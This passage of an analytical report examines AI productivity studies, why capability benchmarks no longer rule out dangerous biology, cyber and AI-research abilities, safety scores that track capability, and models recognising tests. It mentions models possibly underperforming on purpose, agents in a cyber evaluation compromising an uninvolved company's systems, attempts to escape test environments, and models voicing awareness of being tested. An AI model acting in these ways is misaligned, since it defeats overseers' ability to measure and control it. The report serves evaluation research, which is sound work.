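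The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but other things also changed at the company over that period. To separate out the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. About 12% of that gain came when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

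A public target invites people to game it, but the researchers found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have shrunk it. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall, and it is unclear from the data whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

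The count of pull requests also doesn't reflect changes in how code was reviewed. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools did much of the reviewing instead. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but maintenance problems could take longer to appear.

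*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, from lines of code to published software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Most developers who want AI now have it, so the researchers matched each new user with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, after they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone.

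| Measure of output | Multiple with all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% increase in commits therefore shrinks to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (a simplifying assumption), the output of a stage is

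*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If people work as much as before, raising *X* to 2.8 increases *Y* by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase *Y* by only 26%, because someone still has to review the changes and prepare the release.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

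These studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. METR measured how long a fixed task took, He and colleagues counted code changes, and Demirer and colleagues tracked several stages of work up to release. The studies also covered different kinds of developers and projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12% and not statistically significant, which is consistent with METR's finding of no benefit in large, mature projects. The tools also improved between studies, and a short study would miss gains that take months to build up.

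No one could have inferred any of these results from a coding benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified doubled in a year, but such benchmarks only check whether code passes its tests, and much of the work left to people comes after that.

### Two tests of paid work

Even when a benchmark uses real assignments, the result depends on which ones it includes. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 did at least as well as a professional on about 39% of the tasks in GDPval but on fewer than 2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

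OpenAI built GDPval with professionals from 44 occupations, who wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took people about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A second human expert of equal skill would score only a little over 50%, so a score of 39% is closer to human performance than it looks.

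The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average and include architectural drawings, animations, video and games. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so the difference in scores comes more from the tasks than from the standard. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which are easier for a language model to produce than videos or 3D models. Longer projects also have more ways to fail. If a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each part right, it will complete a ten-part project about 3% of the time when every part has to be acceptable. The same model could look fairly competent when tested on single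 parts, even though it would almost always fail the whole project.

Scores on GDPval rose quickly, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied on 70.9% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis also made a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI model does the comparing. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but its ratings compare models with one another and don't show how often a model matches a professional. Neither test's 2025 scores are a good guide to current models, but the gap between them is still a reason not to quote either as the share of work that AI can do.

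### Naam's comparison with company records

Developers now publish some data on how well AI does their own research work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between the two is growing.

Naam puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, at roughly six and nine hours. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

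The benchmark side of this comparison is extrapolated using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's four-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is only 15 times Naam's OpenAI figure. The fair ratio is probably higher, since OpenAI's agents in October were newer than that model, but nobody has measured it. Naam also says that the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, overstated real task lengths more than a hundredfold, but that is a problem with the forecast and is little evidence about benchmarks.

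Naam acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, while OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own work. If those researchers are ten times faster, a job that METR would call a 160-minute task takes one of them 16 minutes, so a model's horizon for the same job could be very different depending on whose time is used.

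OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks. Treating each group as a single task length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives rough time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
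| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figures happen to give the same 80% horizon as Naam's adjusted estimate. On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the reliability level he uses. The 80% figures are also very sensitive to small changes, since moving the 35% in the table by one point either way changes the October horizon to 13 or 20 minutes. Naam had monthly data and may be right about the slow growth at 80%, but these two groups of tasks can't establish it. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

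The company records also cover a different mix of work. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March might come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the work to half, and the rest was all writing that kind of code, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might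 also respond to better agents by giving them harder jobs, which would lower the success rate.

METR and OpenAI also define success differently. In METR's tests, a program marks the finished result and no one helps the model along the way. OpenAI's figures are for tasks that agents complete on their own. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, a person stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in the company's September data. Sometimes the person may have been rescuing a failed attempt, but a researcher can also step in to clarify a vague request or because they have changed their mind. Including vague requests makes the company's data more realistic than METR's, but the success rate then partly depends on how well researchers explain what they want.

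An agent doesn't need to be reliable on its own to be useful. If a researcher can check in five minutes whether an agent has done a three-hour job properly, a 46% success rate saves over an hour per attempt on average. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. But the developers in METR's trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, so researchers' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much time the agents save.

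Benchmarks are still better than company records for comparing models and tracking their progress on one kind of work, because they hold the tasks and scoring fixed. The difference between Google's nine minutes and OpenAI's 16 might reflect the models, the researchers' requests or the way each company counts success. Even a constant 33-fold gap would make benchmark-based forecasts only about 22 months too early at METR's rate of doubling.

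Naam's figures are good evidence that a nine-hour horizon on a benchmark does not mean nine hours of dependable research work. They are weaker evidence that progress in real work has fallen behind progress on benchmarks. A company could test this by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' requests, timing its own specialists on them, and having independent experts grade what each new model produces without help.

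## Why benchmarks can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities

Developers have promised extra safeguards for models that reach a certain level of dangerous capability. To show that a model is below that level, they often rely on tests it fails. For several years there were hard tests that new models couldn't pass, but the best models now pass most of them.

### The upper-bound argument

This way of arguing is called an upper-bound argument because it sets a limit on what the model can do:

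1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass test T.
2. This model fails T, although the testers did their best to bring out its full ability.
3. So this model doesn't have the dangerous capability.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but either premise may be false. A capable model could fail T because the scorer rejects correct answers, or because T demands something an attacker wouldn't need. The testers may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability. In Anthropic's test of speeding up computer code, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Safety training can also hide ability, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's results as a "lower bound"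 on what the model might do.

Even if both premises are sound, passing T doesn't show that a model can carry out the dangerous activity. Developers usually make T easier than the activity itself, so that failing it is convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability. A model can therefore pass T and still be unable to carry out the activity, just as most people who can boil an egg couldn't run a restaurant kitchen.

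The table uses invented numbers to show how much a result should change a tester's mind. In each row, the tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability.

| Test | Chance of passing with the capability | Chance of passing without it | Chance of capability after a fail | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, good elicitation | 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
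| Hard test, poor elicitation | 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 36% |
| Test that most models now pass | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

A model's failure on the hard test is very reassuring if elicitation was good, but much less so if it was poor. A pass on the last test barely raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous, from 10% to 10.5%, but it leaves the tester with no way to lower that estimate.

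According to Epoch AI, some sceptics about AI hacking note that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger. It is weaker evidence that the models are harmless, since safeguards may have stopped attackers, or attackers may not have learned to use the models yet.

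To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer needs only one valid test that the model fails, so the developer can still rule it out after a few tests become saturated. This is no longer possible when the model passes every available test, or when the developer no longer trusts the tests the model still fails.

### Anthropic's tests of AI research

Anthropic's policy requires extra precautions for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." Anthropic fears that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk could not keep up. It built automated tests that such a model should pass, along with easier coding tests for an earlier checkpoint. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of these tests.

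| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold at best with the standard harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Small research projects, weighted score | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified (earlier checkpoint) | 50% | 47% |

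The model was still below the threshold on the last two tests, but neither result gives much support for an upper bound on its capabilities. Anthropic estimated that reaching the compiler threshold would take a person 40 hours, and it did not claim that every entry-level researcher could do it. On the SWE-bench problems, the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45. If the tests for three of those problems rejected correct solutions, the model would have solved 51% of the other 42 and passed. Anthropic describes the 45 as valid, but OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

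Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold. It based its decision primarily on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and a better harness. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimate of the model's abilities on reflection. It gave the final count as 0 of 16.

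METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this survey to be weak evidence. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision, and put the key question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so any changed answers could only make the result more reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question, so after the follow-up Anthropic could accurately report only that the other 15 people put the chance below 50%.

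METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could accelerate enormously without the model fully replacing a researcher.

Anthropic had some better evidence, which came from real work instead of a benchmark. Its records of staff using the model contained many research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are fairly good evidence of an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because a model that keeps failing easy parts of a job can't fully automate it. They are weaker evidence about partial automation, or about what the model could do with a better harness.

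METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but relied substantially on other evidence. METR had run its own tests, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. That record is reassuring, but it was not available before the release. Anthropic said the model's margin to the threshold was unclear, and as a precaution it wrote the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold.

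### Question tests and laboratory work in biology

OpenAI uses four question-based tests to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, a level it calls High. It bases the tests' thresholds on how well experts do. Because GPT-6 Astra refuses to answer many questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Subject of the test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
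|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the result of the third test, but Astra falls short of the threshold on published procedures either way. OpenAI doesn't take this failure to rule out the High level, and it is right not to, because a model could greatly help a novice without matching a strong expert. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as reaching the High level, though it says laboratory studies with people might change this. It is also considering dropping the last two tests in the table because they may be saturated.

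The largest laboratory study so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), suggests that such scores can greatly overstate how much a model helps. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. The participants had no instructor, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

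The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Other results leaned in favour of AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers chose to run an analysis combining all the tasks after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

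Records of how people used the models suggest some reasons for the small effect. Models often got details wrong in the task that most required precision, and novices may not have been able to spot the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual skill. People who used the models more didn't do better.

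The trial is good evidence that these models, despite a high benchmark score in biology, were not a large help to the average novice in mid-2025. But too few people finished for it to show that AI makes no difference. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual 80% reliability would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

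The trial provides even less evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available only partway through, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised models make fewer of the errors that held participants back. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. A determined group might also include people with more training than these novices had. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

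Studies with experts can also rule out a dangerous capability only after someone has decided what result would indicate danger. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write a difficult virology procedure with the model's help and counted the critical failures out of a possible 18, with fewer failures suggesting a more capable model. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but after consulting experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to what real laboratory work requires. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6, above both thresholds. The new threshold may well be more accurate, but it also turned a narrow margin into a comfortable one for the previous model, Opus 4.5, whose users had averaged 5.6 failures.

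### From hacking puzzles to whole networks

Most early tests of hacking ability were isolated puzzles, in which a model had to find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

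A real attack requires many such steps in the right order, across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. In its first tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

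By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also completed the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

A long simulation can go from unsolved to solved very quickly because small gains in reliability multiply. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time. It would probably fail all ten attempts, and a tester might conclude that it was far from able to take over a network. At 96.3% per step it would succeed 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would succeed 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the example shows why it is useful to report how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes.

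AISI's isolated puzzles have also become too easy unless AISI restricts how many tokens models can use. It allows 2.5 million per task, compared with up to 100 million in the simulated networks. Without this restriction, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The restricted test is still useful for comparing models over time, but it can't rule out a capability, because a model that fails might succeed with a larger budget.

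Completing a simulated network does not prove that a model could attack a well-protected one, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI still listed these gaps in July. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. Failure can be just as hard to interpret. The first version of the model didn't complete the second network, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its ability to attack the equipment went largely untested.

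OpenAI had no test that could settle whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

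Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor. OpenAI also had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and produced working attacks. This assessment tested the dangerous capability directly instead of relying on an easier substitute.

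Astra still mostly fails some cyber tests. The testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its assessment, uses real software and hardware instead of staged puzzles. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

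Using this result to argue that Astra was below the Critical level would contradict OpenAI's own finding. The two companies may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's difficulty levels are also predictions, and they didn't match the models' results. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. A test on which models can still improve a lot is good for measuring progress, but it can rule out a dangerous capability only if there is a good argument that a model with that capability would pass it.

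### The forecast for mid-2027 and the alternatives

In 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thought it likely that if AI progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

Parts of the forecast came true early. By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests of AI research were no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities, and by August, OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Biology is a partial exception. In September, OpenAI still used four tests of biological design to conclude that Astra was below that field's Critical level, a threshold well above High. But three of the four were new, and OpenAI was still refining them and their thresholds. Benchmarks can therefore still help rule out some dangerous capabilities, but developers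 may have to replace them with each new model.

The most direct response is to write harder tests, but the METR researcher expects this to become slower and more expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work. At $150 an hour, which METR paid in its first trial with programmers, that would cost $480,000, and the researcher expects hiring specialists to raise the total above $1 million. A large AI company could easily afford this. Time is the more serious obstacle, because models may be able to do the tasks before the test is ready to use.

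More realistic cyber tests also carry risks. David Slater, whose company sells AI-based security testing, told Axios that models were getting better at trying to break out of isolated test environments (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with the test. Slater thinks existing tests are "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but AISI's list of missing defences supports his view.

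Uplift studies measure more directly how much models help people, and they can also provide an upper bound. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues found that an average effect above 2.6-fold was unlikely for the models and people they studied. But the trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A company that waited for such a study before every release would have to release models much less often. Periodic trials could still show how benchmark scores relate to the help people actually get, although that relationship may change as models and their users improve.

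Expert judgement is faster, and METR's suggestions would improve staff surveys. Anthropic could ask more people, use neutral wording and accept any probability, including those below 1%. But the experts could still be wrong. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks; the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. These forecasts erred on the side of caution by overestimating how much AI would help. But the programmers in METR's trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own work, and staff who underestimate a model's abilities could make it look safer than it is.

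Outside assessors can combine all these kinds of evidence and check the developer's reasoning. METR's review of Anthropic's survey found a misreported answer and several flaws in the questions. But METR shared the finished review with Anthropic in late April, more than two months after Opus 4.6 was released, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Assessors are also limited by the evidence available. METR could reach a confident conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the model had already been in use for months.

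The METR researcher also points out that these alternatives mostly serve to show that a model is not yet dangerous. If models keep improving, that will eventually be false, and even an accurate measurement will not be reassuring. OpenAI reached that point with Astra's cybersecurity capabilities, and argued instead that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

One valid test that a model fails can be enough to show that it lacks a dangerous capability, but a high refusal rate isn't enough to show that safeguards will prevent misuse, because an attacker may need only one request to get through. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time.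 OpenAI therefore can't rely on refusals alone. It also uses separate filters, monitors the model's actions and limits who can use its advanced cyber capabilities.

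## Why safety tests may not show how a model behaves in use

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. A model's safety also depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when people use it. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation and 7.4% with one, which is the default for users. The model was equally able to make the transactions in both conditions.

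A single success proves that a model can do something. Its propensity, meaning how often it does that thing, varies with the situation, and testers can change it by trying to elicit the behavior. They therefore can't learn how often a model misleads its users by asking it to mislead them as well as it can.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check for this:

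1. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

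In these selected results, a higher score on the test always means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
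| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68, so the first three tests look much like capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore pass off a larger model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

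ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it acts. More capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on the other two. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may be more likely to track capability than tests of how a model tends to act, but they advise measuring the correlation each time instead of assuming it.

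The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that keeps only the first term correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

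A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general ability. A model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions, which is good for its users. But the correlation is a reason to doubt that a developer's safety work caused the improvement. It was also measured across models ranging from very small to large, so it may not hold among frontier models of similar ability.

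Later studies partly repeat the finding. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ-accuracy behaves like a reasoning test. They also report that model rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests often follow capability more closely than they follow each other. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal tests, however, showed a real difference in behaviour that a capability score wouldn't reveal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

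The two studies seem to disagree about bias, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on most bias tests did not track capability. The choice of questions may partly explain the disagreement. In Ren and colleagues' data, scores on BBQ questions whose answer is in the text had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37.

An agent can score well on a safety test because it is incompetent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the paper's benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored safest on AgentHarm. It came last on part of R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' actions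 from unsafe ones, because it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

R-Judge's main score gives no direct credit for recognising safe records, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The link with capability depends on which score is used. The main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the exam benchmark, but the share of safe records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, so a study of a few models can be badly misleading.

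These results make a single "safety score" hard to defend. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using data from 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in the results, while three explained 77%.

### Whether models recognise a test

Even a test that measures the right behaviour may not predict how a model acts in use if the model can tell it is being tested. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them whether each one came from a test or real use.

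*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models distinguish tests from real interactions as an AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

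Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They compiled 20 questions about where a transcript might have come from, including four from the earlier study. Because questions that suited one model could work badly for another, they chose up to five that worked best for each model. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest model did best.

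These figures have several weaknesses. The tests in the collection were mostly chats, and many were short questions with definite answers, which are easy to recognise as tests. The real interactions came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's traffic. Every judge also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

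Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test can also depend on what it is asked. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, two benchmarks that use realistic work. The model almost never chose "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but chose it about 90% of the time or more when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. It apparently recognised both that the work was useful and that the transcript came from a benchmark.

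Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

Developers usually report how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 80% during training.

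Models continued to voice awareness of being tested at high rates in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. In September, OpenAI published the results of Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at the "extra high" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days for the tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model because the model voiced awareness so often.

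Measurements of how often models voice awareness of being tested can disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found more voiced awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

It is not very reassuring that some models rarely mention being tested, because they may recognise a test without saying so. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time. OpenAI also warns that models' written reasoning may become illegible as training continues.

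### Whether recognition changes behaviour

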